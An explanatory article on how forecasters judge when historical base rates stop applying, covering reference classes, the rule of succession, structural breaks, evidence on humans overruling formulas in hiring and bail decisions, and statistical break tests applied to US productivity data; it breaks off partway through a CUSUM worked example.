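# How forecasters can tell when historical base rates no longer apply

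## What a base rate assumes and how that assumption fails

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the present one. In an example from the course notes *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), 49 of 58 US presidential terms ran their full four years, so the base rate for completing a term is about 84%. Those 58 terms are the reference class, the set of past cases being counted. Insurers use base rates to set premiums, and people who forecast elections or recessions usually start with them.

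A base rate works only while future cases resemble the past cases used to calculate it. Sometimes that resemblance ends, and a rate that predicted well for decades becomes unreliable, usually without any clear signal at the time. Forecasters may notice the change too late, or see a change where there is none.

### The outside view and the inside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view. A forecaster taking it works from the plan, the obstacles and the scenarios that come to mind, while a forecaster taking the outside view asks what happened in a class of similar cases.

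A forecast can differ greatly from past experience even when the forecaster knows the relevant history. *Planning Fallacy* describes a study by Buehler and colleagues in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students also said one day before the deadline.

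*When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck's essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, describes an older experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read personality sketches from a group that they were told contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, or the reverse. They could state the chance that a sketch picked at random was an engineer's, but once they read a particular sketch, they judged by the description and largely ignored the proportions. According to Beck, base rates help because a count of past outcomes includes the effect of every factor at work, even those a forecaster would never think to list.

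There is some direct evidence that using reference classes helps forecasters. For *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a text classifier to recognise whether a forecaster's written reasoning used a reference class, then applied it to tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Among 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament, use of reference classes correlated with accuracy at r = 0.18. In the 2010–2015 tournament, the correlation was 0.32 across 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters, the highest for any feature of the reasoning they measured. These correlations are modest, and may arise because careful people both use reference classes and forecast more accurately. Randomly assigning forecasters to an hour or so of training would provide better evidence. Training did raise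 accuracy in the same tournaments, but it also covered topics besides reference classes. Karvetski and colleagues also acknowledge that a shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude reference class of cases that do not belong together.

### One event, many reference classes

Counting the cases in a class is easy, but choosing the class is harder. Beck traces this difficulty, known as the reference-class problem, to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in the nineteenth century that any individual thing has countless attributes and therefore belongs to countless classes. One of Venn's examples was a consumptive Englishman who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living there and nine in ten consumptives benefit. Both figures can be true, and the man belongs to both classes, so the figures alone can't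 settle which one to use. Most people would use the figure for consumptives, but that choice rests on a judgement about causes that comes from outside the statistics.

The course notes show the same thing with a question from November 2021 about whether Joe Biden would be president on 1 November 2024. Using all past terms gave a probability of 84%. Excluding presidents who left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had reached gave 92%, and actuarial tables for a man of 78 gave 85%. Those answers are close together, but Beck's estimates for a year of US inflation above 5% range from 0% to about 20%, depending on whether the count covers 30 years or 73. Many forecasters missed the 2021 surge in inflation.

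A loose reference class can also have the conclusion built into its definition. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in 2016 after placing him among media-friendly candidates who "could never be president". That description guaranteed that no such candidate had ever won.

Venn advised making the class as specific as possible while leaving enough cases to count. The notes recommend simple classes with only the obvious adjustments, or an average over many classes. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), similarly recommends consulting several models of the world, because which cases look similar depends on the forecaster's model. Averaging protects against one badly chosen class, but much less against an event, such as a pandemic, that has no counterpart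 in any of the classes.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of the reference class problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot escape it by saying that 84% is only an opinion. Philosophers have sometimes treated the problem as a defect of frequentism alone, the theory that a probability is a frequency in a class.

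### The rule of succession and what it takes for granted

A raw count gives 0% for anything that has never happened, which is rarely sensible. The usual repair is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event occurred in s of n past cases, the rule puts the probability that it occurs in the next case at

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

Someone who has been late to both of two meetings gets a 1/4 chance of being on time for the third. An event that hasn't occurred in 30 years gets a 1/32 chance, about 3%, of occurring in the next year.

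The derivation assumes that every case has the same unknown chance θ of producing the event, independently of the others, and that before any data all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s occurrences in n cases, Bayes' rule weights each value of θ in proportion to θ^s(1 − θ)^(n − s). The average of θ under those weights is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had added one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record. With no data the rule gives 50%, which according to the course notes is far too high for, say, the first US president resigning. A forecaster who knows more can start from a different prior, and with a long record the choice of prior matters little.

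The more serious assumption, and the harder one to see, is that the order of the cases makes no difference, since only s and n appear in the formula. Statisticians call this exchangeability. It means that every reordering of the same outcomes, past and future together, is equally probable. Take an event that was absent for ten years and then occurred in each of the next ten. The rule gives 11/22, or 50%, for next year, the same as if the event had occurred in alternate years. But the sequence suggests that something changed halfway, and a count that starts at the change gives 11/12, about 92%.

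A long record makes this worse. With 50 occurrences in 1,000 old cases, the rule gives 5.1%. If the event then occurs ten times in a row, the estimate rises only to 6.0%. The old cases outweigh the new ones for a long time, which is one source of detection delay, the time between a break and when forecasters recognize it.

### How the resemblance ends

Economists call a lasting change in a data series a structural break. They call the period between two breaks, when the process behind the data stays roughly the same, a regime. The simplest break is a change of level, as when an event that used to happen in 5% of years starts to happen in 20% of them. A change of trend is harder to spot early. If output that grew by 2% a year starts to grow by 4%, and a forecaster extends the old trend, output will be only 2% above the forecast after one year but about a fifth above it after ten.

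The variance of outcomes can change while their average stays the same. This affects coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. If outcomes follow a bell curve and their standard deviation doubles, intervals that used to contain 90% of outcomes will contain only about 59%, even though the central forecast needs no change.

The relationship between two variables can also change. An indicator that reliably came before recessions may stop doing so because banks or governments now behave differently, and this can happen without either series looking unusual on its own.

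Other questions have no close precedent, so they never had a suitable count of past cases. *Multitudinous outside views* tries to find the class for Kim Jong-un's survival. It narrows the class from North Korean men to dictators, then to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, which is "a reference class with no other members".

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of x, the known features of a case, while the probability of the outcome y given x stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons,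 where the images look different but the correct labels for cats and dogs are the same. In concept shift, the probability of y given x changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a junction where, under new traffic patterns, the same queue of cars at the lights leads to very different traffic over the next few minutes.

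The distinction matters because a base rate averages over different kinds of cases. Suppose 2% of borrowers with jobs default, 20% of those without jobs default, and 5% of borrowers have no job. The overall base rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If the jobless share rises to 15%, the overall rate becomes 4.7%. This is covariate shift, and a lender who kept separate default rates for the two groups can correct the forecast by reweighting them. If instead the jobless share stays at 5% but borrowers with jobs start to default at 6%, the overall rate becomes 6.7%, and reweighting the old rates by the current shares won't correct the forecast.

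A lender who never recorded employment could not tell these situations apart, because both would look like the same applicants defaulting more often. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that the relation between features and outcome often changes in tables of social and economic data because variables are missing, whereas in image recognition mostly the inputs change. Most forecasting questions about politics or the economy are closer to the tables. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, since nothing in the old data reveals the new relationship. Its remedy is further learning, possibly from new examples with known outcomes. A forecaster would therefore have to wait for some outcomes to arrive or know enough about the causes of the change to expect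 it.

### Allowing for a break in the forecast

A forecaster who suspects a break does not have to choose between keeping the base rate and throwing it out. Let π be the probability that the old pattern has broken, p_old the probability of the event if it has not, and p_new the probability if it has. Then

p = (1 − π)·p_old + π·p_new.

If an event has a 5% chance under the old pattern and a 60% chance under the new one, and the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the pattern has broken, the event's overall probability is p = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. Three quarters of that figure comes from the possibility of a break, even though the forecaster thinks a break is unlikely.

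*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies an equation of the same form to calculated risks of catastrophe. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster if it is, the probability becomes just over one in a million. The paper notes that such a small doubt hardly matters when the original probability is moderate, where it might move 10% to 10.001%. But the chance that a reference class has failed is often much larger than one in a thousand, so in ordinary forecasting the correction can matter even at moderate probabilities. It can also lower a forecast if the old pattern made the event nearly certain.

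The hardest term to estimate is p_new, because the old record contains no cases from the new regime. The forecaster has to borrow a figure from a wider class, an earlier period or a causal argument. π is a little easier to estimate because breaks have a base rate too. A forecaster can count how often comparable patterns broke in the past, although this count needs a reference class of its own. Similarly, Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate of scientific papers to get a rough lower bound on how often arguments are flawed.

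### What a warning is worth

Suppose that 5% of situations are breaks, and that some signal (a statistical test, or an uneasy expert) picks up 60% of breaks but also goes off in 10% of the situations where the old pattern still holds. In 1,000 situations the numbers come out like this:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No break | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

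Of the 125 warnings, 30 are right, so by Bayes' rule the chance of a break after a warning is about 24%. The other 95 warnings are false alarms, and the 20 breaks without a warning are misses. When there is no warning, the chance of a break falls from 5% to about 2.3%.

Reducing the signal's false-alarm rate would do more to make its warnings reliable than increasing its sensitivity. If it caught every break but kept a 10% false-alarm rate, about 34% of warnings would be correct. If it still caught 60% of breaks but had a 2% false-alarm rate, 61% would be correct.

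These probabilities go into the mixture. With 5% and 60% as before, the forecast should be about 18% after a warning and about 6% without one. A forecaster who treats every warning as proof will forecast 60% after each one.

How much that jump affects a forecaster's score depends on the scoring rule. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Biden was still president on 1 November 2024, so the 92% forecast scores 0.0064 and the 84% forecast 0.0256. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in five events given a 20% chance should happen. A forecaster who has been well calibrated for years can become poorly calibrated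 at a break.

If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is 0.3025 both for saying 5% when the truth is 60% and for saying 60% when the truth is 5%, so one missed break is as bad as one false alarm on this score, but the two are not equally common. After a warning from the original signal, when the correct forecast is 18%, the penalty is about 0.175 for jumping to 60% and about 0.017, or a tenth as much, for ignoring the warning and staying at 5%.

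With the better signal, which has 2% false alarms, the right forecast after a warning is about 39%. The penalty is now about 0.113 for staying at 5% and about 0.045 for jumping to 60%, so the forecaster who stays does worse. Which mistake is worse depends on how often breaks occur and how often the signal gives a false alarm, and a forecaster who has kept no record of past warnings knows neither. The practical stakes may also differ from the score. A city may lose much more by trusting old flood tables a year too long than by preparing for a flood that never comes.

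## When people overrule a statistical formula

In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist whose formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema that night. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Meehl spent much of his career arguing that formulas predict better than experts, but he accepted that nobody sensible would keep the 90% estimate after hearing this.

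The formula has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and nobody in the sociologist's sample of several hundred people had one. The doctor has seen the injury, so there is little doubt that the leg is broken. The effect is also close to certain, even without data on how often professors with fresh fractures go to the cinema, because people who can't walk rarely go out in the evening. A forecaster who drops the formula is therefore switching to another reference class, people with newly broken legs, whose rate of cinema visits is near zero.

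Most claimed exceptions are weaker. Suppose a colleague says the professor looked tired. Tiredness is common, so the formula's 90% already reflects many evenings when people were tired. It is also hard to judge from someone's appearance, and tired people often go to the cinema anyway. If the forecaster allows a 30% chance that the formula doesn't apply tonight, and a 50% chance of a visit in that case, the forecast falls from 90% to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%.

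Some of Meehl's contemporaries thought that every person was an exception. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. He was right that further facts about the person could change the figure. But it is hard to improve on a formula by using such facts to overrule it. Reversing a yes-or-no prediction helps only when the formula is wrong. If the formula is right 80% of the time, a person has to pick out cases where it is wrong more than half the time to improve accuracy, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

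### Experts, hiring managers and judges

In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health or behaviour with predictions of the same outcomes by a formula or other fixed rule. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

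*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined what happens when a person sees a formula's answer and decides that this case is different, which a comparison of who predicts better overall doesn't show. The study covered 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms cared a great deal about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first several weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

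For each hire, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant the manager passed over, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants, with green the best rating and red the worst, compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire passes over four greens, making four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, the maximum, so the exception rate is 25%. The average was 22% in the data, which covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

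Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that they did not make exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

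The managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also recorded hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants had turned the job down. But the result held when the analysis covered only pools with at least as many greens as jobs. In another check, greens whom a manager passed over one month but who started work later stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. Exceptions also did not seem to bring in faster workers, at least among the quarter of hires with data on hourly output.

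Judges have more at stake and more information about each person. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

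A strict judge can keep misconduct low by locking more people up, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if free, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone.

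They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% later missed court or were rearrested. The estimated rate if everybody had been released was 14.7%, give or take about a point. If that is right, the people the judges detained were on average safer than the people they released.

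The other 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise), so this doesn't seem to have been luck. The better judges had no more experience than the others, overruled the algorithm about as often, and treated the facts already in the risk score similarly. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but no other background characteristic predicted whether a judge would be.

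The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts predicted little. They were more willing to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such factors were more predictive. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race. After a hearing in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, the weaker judges cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. These differences are only suggestive, because the study could only roughly sort individual judges into the two groups.

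Experience may not have helped because people in both jobs get little feedback on how their exceptions turned out, so they can keep making bad ones for years. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, and Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges would benefit from regular reports on what defendants did after release.

### Exceptions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters in tournaments do get feedback, and they are scored on accuracy. They usually have no formula to overrule, but they must decide when to depart from base rates. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, tested whether training would help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained control group in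 each of four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

The checklist that trainees learned began with comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes. Other topics included averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence, and Chang and colleagues left the question of which parts helped to future work. We also can't tell from the experiment whether trained forecasters became better at spotting real exceptions.

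People who know about base rates can still see exceptions where there are none. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, the forecaster Molly Hickman recalls a question about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. It appeared on INFER, a forecasting platform that the US government uses. In February the ruling junta published new election rules and announced tests of voting machines. The crowd's forecast rose from 35% to 58% in under a month, then drifted down to roughly zero as no election came. One participant told Hickman that when everyone else is making big updates, it is easy to forget how much one's earlier forecast had already allowed for such news.

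She made the other mistake herself in September 2022, when she listed ways Xi Jinping might stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, such as death, a coup or a change of title. She gave each a small probability, combined them, and got a 72% chance that he would stay, while the crowd was at 94%. He stayed, so her Brier score was 0.078 against the crowd's 0.004. Each item on the list was a possible broken leg, and it was easy to keep adding more. But nothing had happened to Xi, and small probabilities are hard to estimate accurately enough to add up.

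The evidence is mixed on whether specialists do better because they know which developments matter. In an earlier project, Philip Tetlock found that experts had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to forecasts the project had collected in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Some concerned which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and others which borders would change. The last of these questions could not be settled until 2022.

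The researchers compared the forecasters with the actual frequency of change over each period, a demanding standard because nobody could have known that figure in 1988 or 1997. Over 25 years the nuclear frequency was 5 in 42, or 12%, and the border frequency was 9 in 40, or 23%. The table below gives the average Brier scores, with the approximate score for stating the overall frequency every time in the first column.

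| Topic | Overall frequency | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat both the base rate and the other forecasters, without raising more false alarms. When they put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but being a specialist made no detectable difference.

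Beating a base rate in this way is easier than recognising a broken leg. The benchmark gave every country the same probability, so a forecaster could improve on it just by knowing that North Korea was more likely than Sweden to become a nuclear power. The specialists' advantage came almost entirely from sorting likely cases from unlikely ones, in effect by using narrower reference classes. That may have worked better for nuclear weapons because a weapons programme needs reactors or centrifuges, which leave visible traces years ahead, though the study didn't test this explanation. The samples were also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Across both years, 15 were nuclear specialists.

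### Evidence from stable settings

All this evidence may understate the value of making exceptions to a formula. Researchers usually test a formula on people much like those it was built from, during a period when little changes. The city's officials had updated the bail algorithm several times to fit recent defendants, and the study's data end in March 2020, when the pandemic halted the algorithm's use. The study therefore omits the months when old patterns of arrest and court attendance were most likely to change. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their results came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

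The objection has some force, because how often a manager is right to overrule the formula depends on how common exceptions are, as well as on the manager's judgement. Suppose a manager notices 60% of real exceptions but also wrongly sees an exception in 10% of ordinary cases. If real exceptions make up 1% of cases, only about 6% of the exceptions the manager reports will be real. If that share rises to 30%, 72% of them will be real, although the manager's judgement is no better than before. Researchers who studied only the period when exceptions were rare would rightly conclude that the manager should follow the formula, but that advice would be wrong after the change.

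Tetlock and colleagues give an example of how a forecasting record from a quiet period can mislead. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave a 13% chance. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better).

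Still, the objection doesn't justify most of the decisions in these studies. Individual exceptions occur even when the overall pattern is stable, as the professor's leg shows, and the best judges apparently found some. But most judges had the same files and made the results worse by overruling the formula. Their reaction to violent crimes by unrelated defendants also suggests that people see exceptions after any vivid event, even one irrelevant to the case. These studies are therefore some evidence about false alarms, but they contain too few real breaks in the pattern, if any, to show how often people would notice one.

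A break also differs from a broken leg in that it affects many cases at once. If court attendance has changed, the algorithm's errors should start to skew in one direction across hundreds of defendants, which a court can check by tracking outcomes. Such a pattern would be much stronger evidence of a change than a judge's feeling that today's defendants are different.

### Testing a claimed exception

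The findings suggest four questions to ask before moving far from a formula or base rate.

1. Could someone else confirm the fact? A doctor can confirm a fracture, but a hiring manager's impression from an interview is much harder to check.
2. Does the forecast already allow for it? Judges of both kinds were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release defendants on probation or parole than others with the same risk score, even though the algorithm already took that status into account. Myanmar's forecasters seem to have counted the prospect of an election twice in a similar way.
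3. Is there a wider class of cases that shows how large the effect is? Injuries that stop people walking are such a class. A missing telephone number seemed important to the weaker judges, but it predicted little about misconduct.
4. Have this person's earlier exceptions improved on the formula? Among the judges, past performance was a better guide than years of experience.

The broken leg passes the first three tests so easily that the fourth is unnecessary. Most claims pass only some of the tests, and then it makes more sense to adjust the formula's forecast partially than to choose between the formula and the exception. Beck advises forecasters to ask whether underlying conditions have changed dramatically and, if in doubt, to keep the base rate. He admits that he stayed too close to it himself when the pandemic was about to push up US inflation.

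Anyone could confirm that there was a pandemic, and the post-war inflation record contained nothing like it. But forecasters lacked a good set of comparable cases to show how much prices would rise. A forecaster who started from a 10% chance of inflation above 5% might have moved to about 20%, to allow for the possibility that the old record no longer applied. If they recorded both figures, and did the same for every later exception, they would eventually have enough cases to answer the fourth question.

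## US productivity growth: testing for a break in a data series

People often see exceptions where there are none, so economists who suspect a lasting change in a data series usually test for it. They have run many such tests on US labour productivity, the amount the economy produces per hour worked. Productivity grew quickly from about 1948 to 1973, slowly for the next two decades, and quickly again from about 1996. These differences compound, so over 20 years output per hour rises by about a third at 1.4% annual growth but by 70% at 2.7%.

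A change of this kind is hard to see as it happens, because productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, put average post-war productivity growth in non-farm businesses at 2.2% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points in the annualized quarterly figures. The 1996 speed-up from the 1973–1995 average was about 1.3 points, only a third of that standard deviation.

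Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, demonstrated the main tests for a structural break on output per hour in US durable-goods manufacturing. The monthly series runs from 1947 to 2001, and a simple model predicts each month's growth from the previous month's:

y_t = α + ρ·y_{t−1} + e_t.

y_t is growth in month t, α and ρ are constants estimated from the data, and e_t is the part of growth left unexplained. Long-run average growth is α/(1 − ρ), so a change in either constant can change the trend. Hansen found strong evidence of a break somewhere between 1992 and 1996, and weaker evidence of breaks in the 1960s and early 1980s. Even with half a century of monthly data, he could date the clearest break only to within about four years.

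### Testing a date chosen in advance

The oldest of these tests, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, needs a suspected break date. The economist fits the model once to the whole series, then separately to the data before and after that date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce:

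F = [(SSE_whole − SSE_split)/k] / [SSE_split/(n − m)].

SSE is the sum of a fit's squared errors, k is the number of parameters that may change at the break, n is the number of observations, and m is the number of parameters in the split model.

Suppose that productivity grows by 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 3, 2, 5, 3 and 2% over ten years, and that a new technology arrived at the end of year five. The simplest model is a constant average. One average for the whole decade is 2%, and the squared errors around it add up to 20. Separate averages are 1% for the first five years and 3% for the last five, with squared errors of 4 and 6, or 10 in total. One parameter may change, and the split model has two, so

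F = [(20 − 10)/1] / [10/(10 − 2)] = 8.

If average growth had not changed, F would exceed 5.32 only 5% of the time in a series this short. In a long series, the threshold is 3.84. An economist who had chosen the break date in advance could therefore reject the hypothesis of no change.

### Searching for the date

Economists rarely know the date of a break in advance. They could run the test at every possible date and keep the largest F, but the usual critical value, 3.84, would then be too low. It limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when they test a single date, and testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance. If they tested every date in the middle 70% of a long series with no break and compared the largest F with 3.84, they would wrongly find a break about a third of the time.

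Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large the biggest F should be when there is no break. For one parameter, with the first and last 15% of dates left out, the 5% critical value is 8.68 according to the more accurate table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, compared with 8.85 in his original table. The critical value rises as the search covers more dates, from 7.87 if the economist leaves out 25% at each end to 9.71 if only 5%. Some dates have to be left out because a break near either end leaves too few observations on one side to estimate anything reliably.

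In the ten-year example, the test gives an F of 3.1 for a break after year two, 8.0 after year five and 4.9 after year seven. The largest, 8.0, now falls short of the threshold of 8.68. That threshold is for long series, and the one for ten observations should be higher. The same data can thus support a break at a date named beforehand but not at one found by searching. An economist who looks at a graph and then tests only the year where the line seems to bend has also searched.

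Andrews's correction can still produce too many false alarms in short series. In his lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested for a break in a seven-parameter model of quarterly US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011. The largest statistic was 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 under the usual large-sample theory. He then used a bootstrap, which generates many artificial series with no break but with errors about as large as the real ones, and records the largest statistic in each. About one in ten of these statistics was at least as large as the one from the real data (p = 0.106), so the apparent break was no longer statistically significant.

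Hansen found strong evidence of a break in the same data when he tested the variance of GDP growth instead of its average, with a bootstrap p-value below 0.001. The estimated variance fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards, part of the long period of lower volatility that economists call the Great Moderation. A forecaster who ignored this drop would have given forecast intervals that were far too wide.

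### Dating several breaks

The natural estimate of a break date is the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. If the errors are much larger at every other date, the estimate is precise, but often many dates fit almost equally well. For the doubtful break in GDP growth, the best-fitting date was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed because the usual intervals are too narrow for small breaks, gave 1981 to 2011, the end of the data. For the drop in variance, the first method gave 1983 alone and the second gave 1980 to 1993.

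A series can also break more than once. Three breaks can be placed in 650 months in about 45 million ways, too many to fit one by one. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a much faster method. Any set of breaks divides the series into unbroken stretches, and 650 months contain only about 210,000 possible stretches, so a computer can calculate the errors for each one once. To find the best pair of breaks, it tries every date for the second break. For each date, it adds the errors of the best one-break fit up to that date to the errors of the stretch that follows. It then picks the date with the lowest total. It can go from two breaks to three in the same way, and so on. Researchers now use similar methods to fit breakpoints to AI benchmark scores.

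*US Labor Productivity*, a worked example for the strucchange package in the statistical language R, applies this method to Hansen's manufacturing series. The last column of the table shows the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower values are better.

| Breaks | Best dates | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −4,221 |
| 1 | December 1981 | −4,220 |
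| 2 | July 1965, April 1991 | −4,213 |
| 3 | August 1956, November 1965, April 1991 | −4,207 |
| 4 | August 1956, July 1965, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,194 |
| 5 | August 1956, July 1965, September 1973, December 1981, May 1991 | −4,176 |

The best single break, 1981, is not in the best-fitting pair, so an economist who fixed 1981 first and then looked for a second date would miss that pair. The number of breaks is also unclear. BIC is slightly better for a model with no break, because it adds about 19 points for each extra break in a series this long and the first break improves the fit by only about 18. But Andrews's test does find a break, since the same fits give a statistic of about 18, against a 5% critical value of 11.72 for two parameters.

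Both calculations assume that the size of the errors stays the same. Jimeno, Moral and Saiz (2006), in *Structural Breaks in Labor Productivity Growth*, found that the variance of US productivity growth seemed to shift around 1983, and warned that such a shift makes tests for a change in the average less reliable. They studied GDP per hour worked in the whole economy. Only one of three tests for any instability detected it for the United States, but the Bai–Perron tests indicated at least one break. The best dates for two breaks were about 1973 and 1996–97. They say Hansen found the same two breaks in manufacturing, but the strucchange example places a break in 1973 only when the number of breaks is set to five.

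### Noticing a break as it happens

All these tests are retrospective. In 2001 Hansen had years of data on both sides of the breaks he was looking for, whereas a forecaster needs to know whether the latest few observations belong to a new regime. Searches with 15% trimming exclude those dates, and even tests that include them have little data from after the possible break.

A delay in recognising a break can lead to policy mistakes. Kahn and Rich describe a widely held view that policymakers in the 1970s took many years to realise that productivity growth had slowed around 1973. On this view, they overestimated how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

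Each repetition of a standard test as new data arrive adds another chance of a false alarm. If someone tests the average of all the data so far at the 5% level after each equal batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that anyone who repeats such a test indefinitely is certain to detect a break that never happened.

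The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to monitor a series continuously in 1954, originally for factory inspection. His method, called CUSUM (for cumulative sum), adds up how far each observation exceeds what the old regime would lead one to expect:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − a).

Here x_t is the new observation, μ is the old average, and a is an allowance, usually half the smallest rise worth detecting. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so years of low growth don't offset a later rise. The total triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. A second total, with the signs reversed, can detect a fall.

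In the ten-year example, suppose the forecaster knows from earlier records that average growth is 1% and wants to detect a rise of one percentage point. Then μ = 1 and a = 0.5, so the forecaster subtracts 1.5 from each observation.

| Year | Growth (%) | Growth minus 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
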